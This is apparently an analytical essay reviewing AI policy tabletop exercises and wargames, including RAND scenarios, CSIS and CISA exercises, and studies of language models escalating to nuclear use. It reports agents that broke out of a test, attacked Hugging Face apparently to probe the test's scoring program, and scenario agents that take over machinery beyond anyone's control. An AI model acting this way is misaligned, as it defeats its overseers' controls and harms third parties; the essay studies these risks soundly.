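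Some of the actions also don't fully deserve the label "no-regret". Isolating a data centre may help against all three suspects, but it cuts off any hospital or bank that relies on the computers there. Participants complained that they could not estimate the economic and social side effects of emergency measures. RAND's participants in 1995 mostly opposed shutting down threatened systems, but thirty years later those in all four runs wanted to.

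The change may be sensible, because there is more reason to disconnect systems when an AI agent is copying itself than when a saboteur has already done the damage. But the designers had also suggested disconnecting them, since their summary of the first turn describes the government as already considering a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents.

### After the agents are identified

The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their aims because they do not communicate.

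In all four runs, participants wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They wanted specialists who could quickly capture and study a copy of the model, and some suggested partnering with AI companies because most people with the necessary skills work there. Participants also wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

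Some of the participants' requests conflict. Participants in every run said that cooperation with China would be vital and that a private channel to Beijing, set up beforehand, would help. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, but military movements that might deter them could look like preparations for an attack. In each run, some participants wanted a plan to keep AI research going because they expected to need AI for defence. That plan would have to exempt certain data centres from the shutdowns the committee was recommending.

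In two runs, participants openly disagreed about public messaging. Some thought civilians might have to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. The two groups agreed only that the government would need an effective message.

In one run, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications, on which all the plans for working with companies and allies depended. This may be the most useful observation, and it is worth following up even if it did not recur in other runs. Officials can check whether the people on their contact lists could still reach one another without commercial networks.

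Other conclusions provide little evidence about the real world. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far, but the designers had decided how far the agents spread. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how loss of control might happen, and say they emphasised it because the potential harm is so large.

### The people around the table

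Most of the people who played the president's advisers had never been officials. The table counts seats, so anyone who took part twice would be counted twice.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
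| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Current or former officials took 17 of the 50 seats. They filled all 11 seats in the fourth run and six of the 39 (about 15%) in the other three. The players in the third run were nine junior analysts, two senior analysts and one person from government. Officials with relevant experience included former deputy secretaries and serving officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies.

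The dispute over attribution, the doubts about shutdowns and the wish for a channel to Beijing came up in all four runs, including the one made up entirely of officials. But Smith and colleagues do not say which runs produced the points that arose only once or twice, so those may reflect the concerns of junior researchers. Four runs are also too few to show that most comparable groups would raise the same points.

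The recruitment probably favoured people who already took the subject seriously. RAND invited officials whose offices dealt with AI, then added agencies that AGI might affect, policymakers who had worked on AI or shown an interest in it, and people its own experts recommended. It chose the analysts for their familiarity with AI and its implications for national security. These participants may know which questions to ask, but they are a poor sample for estimating how many officials would find the scenario believable.

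### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents carried out a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but investigators did not at first know who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers had probably been its own agents and moved to contain them, as its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* described in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation the same month. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack during a test of their hacking abilities, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another.

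As in Robot Insurgency, the victim of the July 2026 attack discovered it before anyone had traced it to AI agents acting outside their instructions. The explanation also came after a similar interval. It takes a week in the scenario, and in July 2026 it took nine days from the start of the attack and four from its disclosure. RAND's designers were therefore right to make participants give advice before knowing that AI agents were responsible.

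The two cases differ in the scale of the attack and in how much investigators could find out. The scenario's agents kill people, take over machinery around the world and are under nobody's control. The real agents were running in one company's test, and that company could examine its records and act against them. Participants in Robot Insurgency had to guess the motives of an AI that would not communicate, whereas METR had evidence of what the real agents had written to one another. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

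OpenAI, not a government agency, identified the agents. This supports the participants' view that the government would depend on AI companies for attribution, but the circumstances were favourable for attribution. If the agents had been running an open-weight model on rented servers, the model's developer would probably have had no record of what they did. Even a company with such records might delay telling anyone.

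The real case also raises the question of what a government should do about a domestic company whose agents have attacked another company. Robot Insurgency gives this question little attention. Participants asked for ways to trace agents to their owners and to distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks, but most of the responses they discussed were directed at a foreign enemy, terrorists or agents that nobody controlled.

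### Four other crises

RAND has published separate findings on several other scenarios, in which participants faced quite different problems.

| Scenario | Runs | Crisis in the script | What participants wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China plans to reach AGI within a year, then an American company claims to have done so | Means of checking such claims and a framework for working with AI companies |
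| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A Chinese AI system shuts American spies out of Chinese networks, then cyberattacks hit the United States and Taiwan | Better intelligence on the system and playbooks for protecting infrastructure |
| Viral Uplift | 10, with 119 participants | The accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, and others race to make similar weapons | Biological surveillance and early warning |
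| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits American anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure | Faster attribution and better coordination with states and allies |

Two Moonshots is the least like a conventional emergency, since nobody has attacked anyone. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise. The committee first learns that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

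Participants first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They then disagreed about what China would gain by reaching AGI first. Those who thought the winner would keep a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, which would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Others worried more about dangers to humanity, and would have given up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. To speed up American companies, participants often suggested capital investment and looser energy regulations, and some proposed giving them access to sensitive or even classified data.

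Participants' estimates of how much time they had depended on what they meant by AGI. A committee could therefore believe it was arguing about strategy when its members were using the same word for different things. The allied game of the early 1960s had exposed a similar problem in its staged plan. Officials could prevent some of this confusion by agreeing beforehand on which test results would justify which measures.

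Participants in Cyber Surprise were more willing to take risks. According to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, RAND ran six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior security officials. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers a Chinese AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs software flaws. As the system comes into use, the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks strike American manufacturing, banks and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to China but is not conclusive. LING MAO may have escaped its operators' control, or someone else may be exploiting the confusion.

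Many participants wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it, and some suggested acquiring the model through an intelligence operation. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". The script gave even cautious participants a strong reason to act before their advantage expired, much as the hydrogen-bomb rules in the mathematicians' Cold War Game could reward a player for striking first.

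Their advice is therefore weak evidence of how aggressive American officials generally are towards China. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, participants in every run wanted to cooperate with Beijing. The groups had different members, and the scripts also gave them different incentives. To separate these effects, RAND could have some groups play a version of Cyber Surprise in which American access to Chinese networks is secure for another year.

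Of these four exercises, Viral Uplift has the clearest account of its size. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. Participants debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and about how much scientific and commercial progress to sacrifice for security.

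The participants in Viral Uplift gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. Exercise Cygnus had skipped this early stage of an outbreak. The Viral Uplift scenario may have led participants to give detection more weight, but they had also lived through COVID-19. The exercise could have brought out a lesson they already knew, which would still be useful if the government had not acted on it. Better surveillance would also help against natural outbreaks, so the case for it does not depend on an AI-generated virus being likely.

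RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes games in which former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers responded to a Chinese influence campaign about AI's safety and its effect on jobs. The campaign escalated into physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Participants had trouble distinguishing protest from foreign interference, and thought state and local officials might face the crisis first, with too little information from Washington.

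RAND lists among its findings the players' conclusion that hostile messages succeeded because the targeted people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This could not have come from the players' own play, because the exercise included no public for anyone to persuade. The players were reacting to a story in which the campaign had already worked, so they were explaining the designers' plot. Researchers could test the explanation by showing such messages to people with different levels of trust.

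### Larger collections and what recurs in them

RAND has started to combine sessions from several scenarios. Its synthesis on loss of control covers 26 sessions held between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios as different as Cyber Surprise and one about the geopolitics of energy on the Korean Peninsula. Combining them makes the result less likely to depend on one script, but a reader would need counts for each scenario to know whether a recommendation came from all five or mainly from one.

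The newer economic synthesis also covers 26 sessions, held from April 2025 to May 2026. Players in nearly every session warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. They also expected income-tax revenue to shrink as demand for public spending rose, and worried that a few AI companies might become as powerful as governments. Faster adoption of AI might keep the United States level with China but worsen unrest at home, and players found no easy way to resolve this trade-off. RAND recommends emergency spending powers triggered when job losses pass a set level, and trials of shorter working weeks and a universal basic income. One of the two scenarios is called Economic Crisis, so the warnings about jobs partly repeat its premise. The proposed trials are more useful than the warnings because their results would show whether these policies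 work.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 sessions that took place in Europe or used European scenarios. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three more for senior officials in Europe. The collections may overlap, so adding up the sessions could count some of them twice. For example, the Business and Civil Society scenario appears in both the economic synthesis and the one on loss of control.

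Several conclusions recur across the series because the scenarios share the same elements. Participants in Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare all struggled with attribution, but RAND had written each scenario to make attribution difficult. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence that attribution can take days. China is a rival or a suspect in all three exercises and in Two Moonshots, so the frequent attention to China does not show that officials would think of it first in a crisis that gave them no reason to. The demand for playbooks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because notetakers were listening for it.

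A stronger pattern is that the government knew too little about the AI systems involved. In Two Moonshots, participants could not tell whether a company had achieved what it claimed. In Cyber Surprise, they did not know how good the Chinese system was, or even how far comparable American models had progressed. Participants in Robot Insurgency lacked people who could examine a captured model. RAND's economic report recommends that the government evaluate advanced systems itself instead of relying on companies' reports.

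These scenarios have little in common, and most AI expertise is in private companies, so the gap is unlikely to come from one designer's plot. The sessions are not fully independent evidence, since one RAND centre organised them and many participants already worked on AI policy. An official could check the point without another session by finding out how long the government would take to get access to a company's newest model and how many government staff could test it.

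## AI exercises for serving officials and legislators

Most of the people who advised the fictional president in Robot Insurgency had never been officials, but RAND Europe has run a similar exercise with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. They played a cabinet dealing with a dangerous AI model that its own government had promoted and paid for. Members of the US Congress, American cyber officials and Canadian security officials have also taken part in AI exercises, each with a different purpose. All of these exercises led to published advice, which no government was obliged to follow.

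### A model with the government's backing

RAND Europe developed its three exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. According to Shamir and colleagues, 15 to 20 senior officials in each session played cabinet members for two turns, using RAND's "Day After" method. In the first turn, criminals carry out large-scale cyberattacks by exploiting FlowGPT, an advanced model whose developer the state has publicly backed and funded. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. The cabinet could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but it has no similar leverage over criminals who run their own copies of the open-weight model.

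The first turn gives the cabinet a conflict of interest. Restricting FlowGPT may protect the country, but ministers would have to admit that they had supervised the project badly, and they would damage a company they regard as a strategic asset. They therefore have a reason to believe reassuring risk assessments from the developer, which has its own reason to play down the danger. They also have no reliable way to test the model, so they depend on the assessments the developer chooses to provide.

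This could distort a decision, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the attacks would cause damage of 100 if the cabinet did nothing, and restricting FlowGPT would cost the economy 40. The restriction stops most of the attacks in the first turn but few in the second, because criminals switch to the open-weight model. The ministers privately count the embarrassment of admitting their mistake as a further loss of 50.

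| Cabinet's choice | Damage from attacks | Economic cost | Loss to the country | Loss as ministers count it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1: leave FlowGPT alone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Turn 1: restrict FlowGPT | 20 | 40 | 60 | 110 |
| Turn 2: leave FlowGPT alone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Turn 2: restrict FlowGPT | 80 | 40 | 120 | 170 |

In the first turn, the country would be better off if the cabinet restricted FlowGPT, but the ministers prefer to leave it alone. In the second, leaving it alone is better for both the country and the ministers. This makes self-interest harder to detect, because a minister who only wants to avoid embarrassment can now soundly argue that criminals would switch models. He could have made the same argument in the first turn by predicting that a rival would soon appear.

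Participants noticed the problem, and Shamir and colleagues list dealing with a "national AI champion" among the issues that dominated all three sessions. The exercises cannot show how much the state's backing of the developer affected the officials' advice, because every session included it. RAND could find out by giving some groups the same crisis with a developer that had never received public money. The pressure on a real cabinet would probably be greater, since no participant had staked a career on FlowGPT.

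### What the officials asked for

According to Shamir and colleagues' summary, participants had to decide when fast, widespread cyberattacks amounted to a national crisis instead of a routine operational problem. They also considered whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted states or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Wider sharing could help more victims protect themselves, but it could also show a hostile government which weaknesses had not been fixed.

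Their proposals for protecting critical infrastructure included restricting access to the AI model and simulating attacks on vulnerable systems. A cabinet that chose both might have to exempt its own testers from the restriction, since a realistic simulation could require the model the criminals were using.

The officials wanted governments to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, because they had spent time they needed for the response debating what they were facing. Such a threshold would also reduce the conflict of interest, since ministers would set it before they knew which company's model would cross it. It would have to depend on something the developer does not measure, such as the number of hospitals that had lost their computer systems.

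They also asked for independent experts to evaluate AI models, who would be useful in both turns and might find the open-weight model easier to examine. A third proposal was to use public funding and government contracts to get more information from developers. This would help mainly in the first turn. The developer of the rival model may not want the government's money. Even with FlowGPT, a threat to withdraw funding might not be believable, because carrying it out would damage the government's own investment.

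Other priorities would help regardless of which model the criminals used. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed government systems and infrastructure were to AI-enabled attacks, so participants couldn't tell which to protect first. Participants thought specific, practical advice to the people most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence. They also wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly, since negotiations begun during the crisis were too slow.

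These priorities are not independent evidence that the organisers' concerns are right, because RAND and its partners based the exercise on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the risks of advanced AI. The UK institute and Mila provide the review's secretariat, and RAND was among its outside reviewers. Stephen Clare co-wrote the account of the exercises and was a lead writer of an update to the review by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025). The overlap is understandable, since the exercise was meant to help officials work through risks that the review had already identified. The absence of a baseline assessment, however, is a finding about the participants' own agencies, which they knew better than the designers did, and each government can check it.

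### Other players and other products

The House war game, the American cyber exercise and the Canadian workshop had less in common with one another than the three European sessions did.

| Exercise | Players | Purpose | Published product |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House of Representatives, July 2026 | Members and staff of two committees | Show lawmakers the choices in a cyber conflict with China | Article with advice to Congress |
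| US cyber agency, June 2024 | More than 50 people from agencies and companies | Practise a joint response to an AI security incident | Guide to sharing information |
| Canada, March 2025 | About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives | Explore how AI could affect national security by 2030 | Report with scenarios and recommendations |

### Lawmakers in a Taiwan crisis

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the House war game on 21 July 2026. Its account, *Red Kraken*, describes a crisis set in the summer of 2027. China holds a huge military exercise that effectively cuts Taiwan off, while American intelligence sees preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that US forces would need. Members of the House's homeland security committee and select committee on China played Washington, and an AI agent called Red Kraken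 played Beijing.

Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as stolen credentials and the manipulation of logistics software. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. Over three moves, the members spread their defences widely. Red Kraken first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then turned to commercial logistics software and IT services, which the members had left exposed, and finally to the data that planners use to schedule cargo. This was a true wargame, although CSIS also calls it a tabletop exercise.

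CSIS concluded that each defensive choice revealed the Americans' priorities and let the attacker move towards weaker targets. The rules made this almost inevitable. With 20 tokens on each side and Beijing choosing second, the Americans could not protect all ten targets. If they put two tokens on every target, Beijing could win four of them by putting five on each. If they put four on each of five targets and left the rest undefended, Beijing could win the other five with three tokens each.

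The members protected large transport hubs before the commercial services on which the hubs depend. Lawmakers may underestimate those services, though one game is weak evidence of that. The length of the port disruptions is less informative, since it came from a model that CSIS built.

CSIS recommends that Congress fund more games with AI opponents, test draft bills in them and work with think tanks such as CSIS. It stands to benefit from this advice. It also proposes federal help for state and local cyber defence, and a lasting renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress has repeatedly extended for short periods. One of the bills it supports was already before Congress in June, so its passage would not by itself show that the game had influenced anyone.

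The committees had also been working on the subject for months. In April their chairmen had opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models. In May, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), the committee's members had watched the AI company Anthropic demonstrate Mythos, a model that can find software flaws. Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the members' participation, said after the game that the United States should explore including cyber weapons in its military sales to other countries, and that Taiwan was poorly prepared. He also called for a decisive American lead in AI, but that is harder to connect with the game, because the organisers had assumed from the start that China would have a model as capable as Mythos.

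### A playbook for companies and agencies

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wanted a practical result from the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, held in June 2024. Participants met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia and practised sharing information after a cyber incident involving an AI system. CISA held a second exercise that September, about an incident in financial services. In January 2025 it published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which sets out what companies should report about an attack or a newly discovered weakness and what the agency will do with the information.

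The playbook that came out of CISA's exercises gives governments and developers an agreed way to exchange information, one of the needs that the European officials later identified. But CISA made every action in it voluntary, so a company that fears embarrassment can keep an incident to itself, as FlowGPT's developer could. The playbook also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which legally protects companies that share information about threats. If Congress let that law lapse, companies would have less reason to follow the playbook. A lasting renewal would strengthen the playbook and carry out one of CSIS's recommendations.

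Federal agencies have separate playbooks for cyber incidents. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for CISA to revise them to cover AI systems. This shows continued interest in the problem, but not that the 2024 exercises prompted the proposal.

### Canada's five futures

On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how Canadian officials considered possible futures for AI by 2030, without having to manage a crisis. The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control, and three possibilities for how many companies or countries lead the field, then chose five scenarios from the 30 combinations.

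In one of the five scenarios, AI progress stalls but businesses adopt existing systems widely. In another, AI advances quickly without quite matching people at every kind of mental work. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work. Several rival owners control it in one, a single owner does in another, and nobody does in the last. The organisers favoured extreme cases, which they thought governments had neglected. They considered controllable superintelligence highly unlikely, at least in the near future, but included it because some companies and policymakers hope for it.

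Cass-Beggs and da Mota say the workshop's overarching finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including the possible development of AGI or superintelligence within five years. The organisers had written both into the scenarios, so the case for preparing rests instead on their argument that even a 5% chance in the next five years would be too serious to ignore. That argument justifies cheap measures, such as planning how essential services would continue if a government had to shut down the internet. It gives weaker support to their proposal to prevent anyone from developing such systems until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, because a worldwide ban would be much harder to enforce and could delay the benefits they expect from AI.

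It is also hard to tell how much of the advice came from the officials. Cass-Beggs and da Mota drew their main messages from the discussion and other published work, and adapted the scenarios from a paper they had sent to participants beforehand. They invited participants to comment on a draft, but warned that the final version did not necessarily reflect the views of every participant or their organisation.

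Others left out that qualification when they cited the exercise. In August 2026, the Network for Strategic Analysis' essay *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* described the exercise as concluding that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. The essay also mentioned that the Privy Council Office had co-hosted the exercise, so readers might mistake this conclusion for the office's own position, a kind of misreading Levine had warned about in 1964.

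The workshop's influence on the Canadian government is less clear. Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight organisation, provided facilitators for two of the discussion groups. It later published four scenarios of its own in *Foresight on AI* (2026), but it might have done so without the workshop, since its job is to study possible futures.

### Whether anyone had to respond

A research report cannot bind a government, even if senior officials helped produce its findings. RAND published the European results on 1 July 2026, and most of the priorities would take more than a few months to carry out, because agencies need staff before they can evaluate models and countries need time to negotiate a joint response. But a government could quickly appoint someone to draft a crisis threshold and set a date for a decision, which would be an early sign that the exercise had affected its work.

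The results of an exercise are easier to act on when it tests an existing plan. On 10 and 11 June 2026, about 5,000 experts tested the EU's 2025 plan for cyber crises in an exercise run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Brussels Times' *Rail and port attacks drive EU's first cyber defence test* (2026). The plan sets out who does what, so if participants find that two bodies both think they are in charge, officials can correct it. The officials who played FlowGPT's cabinet often had no such plan to correct. But officials may still leave a plan's flaws in place, as Britain showed when it did not finish revising its influenza strategy after Exercise Cygnus.

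Unlike most players, lawmakers can change the law. But the House game gave them no formal follow-up task, and members of two committees cannot pass a bill without the rest of Congress. A committee could give a game more influence by publicly stating which recommendations it accepts and asking the responsible agencies to report back at a hearing. Members who reject CSIS's advice would then also have to explain why.

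### Candour and outside checks

Reporters had to leave the House game after the opening remarks so that lawmakers and staff could speak more candidly, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). The Canadian workshop used the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify who said it.

There are good reasons to keep these exercises private. A member of Congress who suggests delaying troop movements in a game may not want an election opponent to use the suggestion in an advertisement. A European official might not say publicly that a minister should abandon a company the government had promoted. Privacy may be especially useful in an exercise about a conflict of interest, where an honest answer could embarrass the participant's own government.

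It is hard to tell how much closing the doors increased candour. In April 2023 the House select committee on China had played a Taiwan war game in front of an Associated Press reporter. Knickmeyer (2023), in *Lawmakers war-game conflict with China, hoping to deter one*, described the board, the players and the heavy losses. That game had a different scenario, and nobody can compare what members said in it with what they said behind closed doors three years later.

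Secrecy also makes it harder to check the organisers' account. Just before play began in July 2026, they told reporters about a final scenario in which attackers trick an AI system into following malicious instructions. CSIS later described the third move as Red Kraken's response to gaps in the American defences. Both accounts could be accurate if the organisers combined a prepared story with the agent's free choices. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the attack came from each, although CSIS presents the agent's ability to adapt as one of the game's main strengths.

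The public also hears mainly from participants who choose to speak. McCaul told reporters what he had learned, but members who drew other conclusions may have kept quiet. Before play began, he had already said that cyberattacks would always come first in a war and that China was only three to five months behind the United States in AI. His later statements therefore don't show how much the game changed his mind or whether other members agreed with him.

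Organisers can publish much more without attributing remarks to anyone. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes the principles that governed an AI playing Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. CSIS could release the Americans' token allocations from the House game, which are only thirty numbers, one for each of ten targets in each of three moves. RAND Europe could ask each official to write down privately, in both turns, whether to restrict FlowGPT, and publish the combined totals from all three countries. Readers would then learn how many officials changed their advice after the open-weight model appeared, and no official or government would have to defend an answer.

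## Computer programs and language models as players

The AI agent that played Beijing in the House war game had predecessors at RAND in the 1980s. In the RAND Strategy Assessment System, computer programs could play the American and Soviet leaderships from the start of a crisis to nuclear war, and analysts wrote the rules that determined their moves. Most recent automated players are language models, programs trained on huge collections of text to produce text of their own, and nobody can list the rules behind their choices. Both kinds of program can easily play the same game many times. Repeated games can show how a program behaves in a particular game, but showing that a government would behave the same way requires other evidence.

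### RAND's automated superpowers

Around 1979 the Pentagon began looking for a method that would combine the political detail of war games with the rigour of mathematical models. Much of the interest in games came from Andrew Marshall, who had refereed the social scientists' game in 1956 and now directed the Pentagon's assessments of the military balance. Paul Davis, a former defence official who led the resulting RAND programme, wrote in *RAND's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (1984) that war games were slow and expensive, and that one game could not support a conclusion about policy, much as Levine had argued in 1964.

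The mathematicians who designed RAND's first Cold War Game had also wanted repeatable games, but they kept human players. Davis's team replaced every part of the game with a program. A Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet leaders, a Blue Agent made them for the American leaders, a Scenario Agent decided what other countries did, and a Force Agent calculated the results of battles. People could still take over any of these roles. Davis and Winnefeld (1983), in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, presented automation as a way to analyse many scenarios instead of one.

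The Red Agent that RAND demonstrated in January 1981 chose its moves by analogy. Its designers used 15 measurements, such as the location and level of the fighting, to describe a crisis, and stored a suitable Soviet action for each of a small number of cases. In a new crisis, the program found the stored case with the most similar measurements and took the action stored for it.

An invented example with two measurements shows how this worked. In the current crisis, the fighting has an intensity of 4 out of 10 and is 6 units from the Soviet border. In one stored case, with intensity 5 and distance 2, Moscow sends reinforcements. In another, with intensity 8 and distance 6, it offers a ceasefire. The current crisis is √(1² + 4²) = 4.1 from the reinforcement case and 4.0 from the ceasefire case, so the program offers a ceasefire. If the designers count distance half as much, the reinforcement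 case is √(1² + 2²) = 2.2 away, and the program sends troops. The designers had to set such weights by judgement, and a user who saw only the move could not tell how much it depended on them.

The later Red Agent always followed a war plan, such as a conventional invasion of West Germany. It kept to the plan as long as the advance stayed within limits written into it. If NATO halted the advance, the program reassessed the war and set a limit on escalation, an objective and a strategy. These choices ruled out most of the stored plans. The program then tested a remaining plan in a smaller game inside the main one, using the Soviet leaders' assumptions about the Americans, other countries and combat. If the plan succeeded there, the program adopted it. Otherwise it looked for another. The assumptions could be wrong, so the Soviet side could choose a plan that failed against the actual Blue Agent.

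These decisions followed "if ... then" rules. One example in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) treats NATO mobilisation as warning of a conventional war in Europe. RAND couldn't copy the rules from experts, since nobody had experience of a war between the superpowers. The analysts therefore modelled several Soviet leaderships, called Ivans, and several American ones, called Sams. They wrote a short essay on each leadership's values and temperament and filled in a checklist that included its willingness to use nuclear weapons.

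With three Ivans, two Sams and two assumptions about America's allies, analysts could run all 12 combinations to see whether a strategy worked only against a cautious Ivan. The runs could not show which Ivan was closest to the real Soviet leadership. Davis and colleagues thought writing the rules was useful in itself, because two specialists who disagreed about Soviet behaviour had to state the situation they had in mind. In *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (1989), Davis said this rigour could change basic views about escalation, and that working with such programs had enormous potential.

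Government users eventually abandoned the programs as practical decision-making tools because the rules had become too complex to interpret or control, according to a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith, as summarised in Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline*. This was disappointing because RAND had designed the system to be understandable, and had even created a programming language close to English so that analysts could read and change the rules. But in 1984 Davis had already complained that some colleagues were attached to techniques that made each line clear but the program as a whole hard to understand.

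### Twenty-one nuclear crises

A language model can read a description of a crisis and write a plausible response, with reasons, without needing hand-written rules about NATO mobilisation. Early studies found these responses worrying. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reported that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were more aggressive and were easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

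In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games between newer models. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

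In every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. If an action involved nuclear weapons, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would make it more severe, and the opponent would not know it was an accident.

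Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. Full nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it deliberately and twice because accidents escalated lesser attacks or threats by GPT-5.2.

The 95% may overstate how often states used nuclear weapons, because it covers every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on Payne's scale of escalation, and two of the higher actions are threats to destroy cities. Three times, a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If each threat came in a different game, and nobody in those games went on to use a nuclear weapon, actual use would have occurred in 17 games, or 81%.

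The percentage is also a share of games, and Payne's games were long. They averaged nearly 16 turns with two players, which gave the models about 31 chances per game to use a nuclear weapon. If the models independently had a 9% chance of using one at each choice, about 95% of games would include nuclear use. At the same rate, a two-turn game, such as SIGMA I-64, would include it about a third of the time. Real choices affect one another, so this is only a rough guide, but it makes the contrast with Pauly's human players, who used nuclear weapons in two of 26 games, smaller than it looks.

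The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. The models did not see the numbers attached to the actions, but they saw what had happened in earlier turns. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that a concession normally lost territory, and the models had been warned in their briefings that a state that backed down would lose its allies or invite further challenges.

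GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne concludes that testers should not trust a model that seems restrained until they have also tried it under time pressure. The advice is sound, but he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. In one story, survival required "decisive nuclear action", which would be a reason to attack even with no deadline.

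### Why the models escalated

In September 2026 War on the Rocks published a reply from researchers who had expected similar results but did not get them. Their models played Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the models carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided war again, without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

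They concede that a few runs of each version cannot explain the difference, but those runs can still show that Payne's rate does not apply to every game. If the true rate of nuclear use in their first version had been 95%, the chance of three runs in a row without it would have been about 1 in 8,000.

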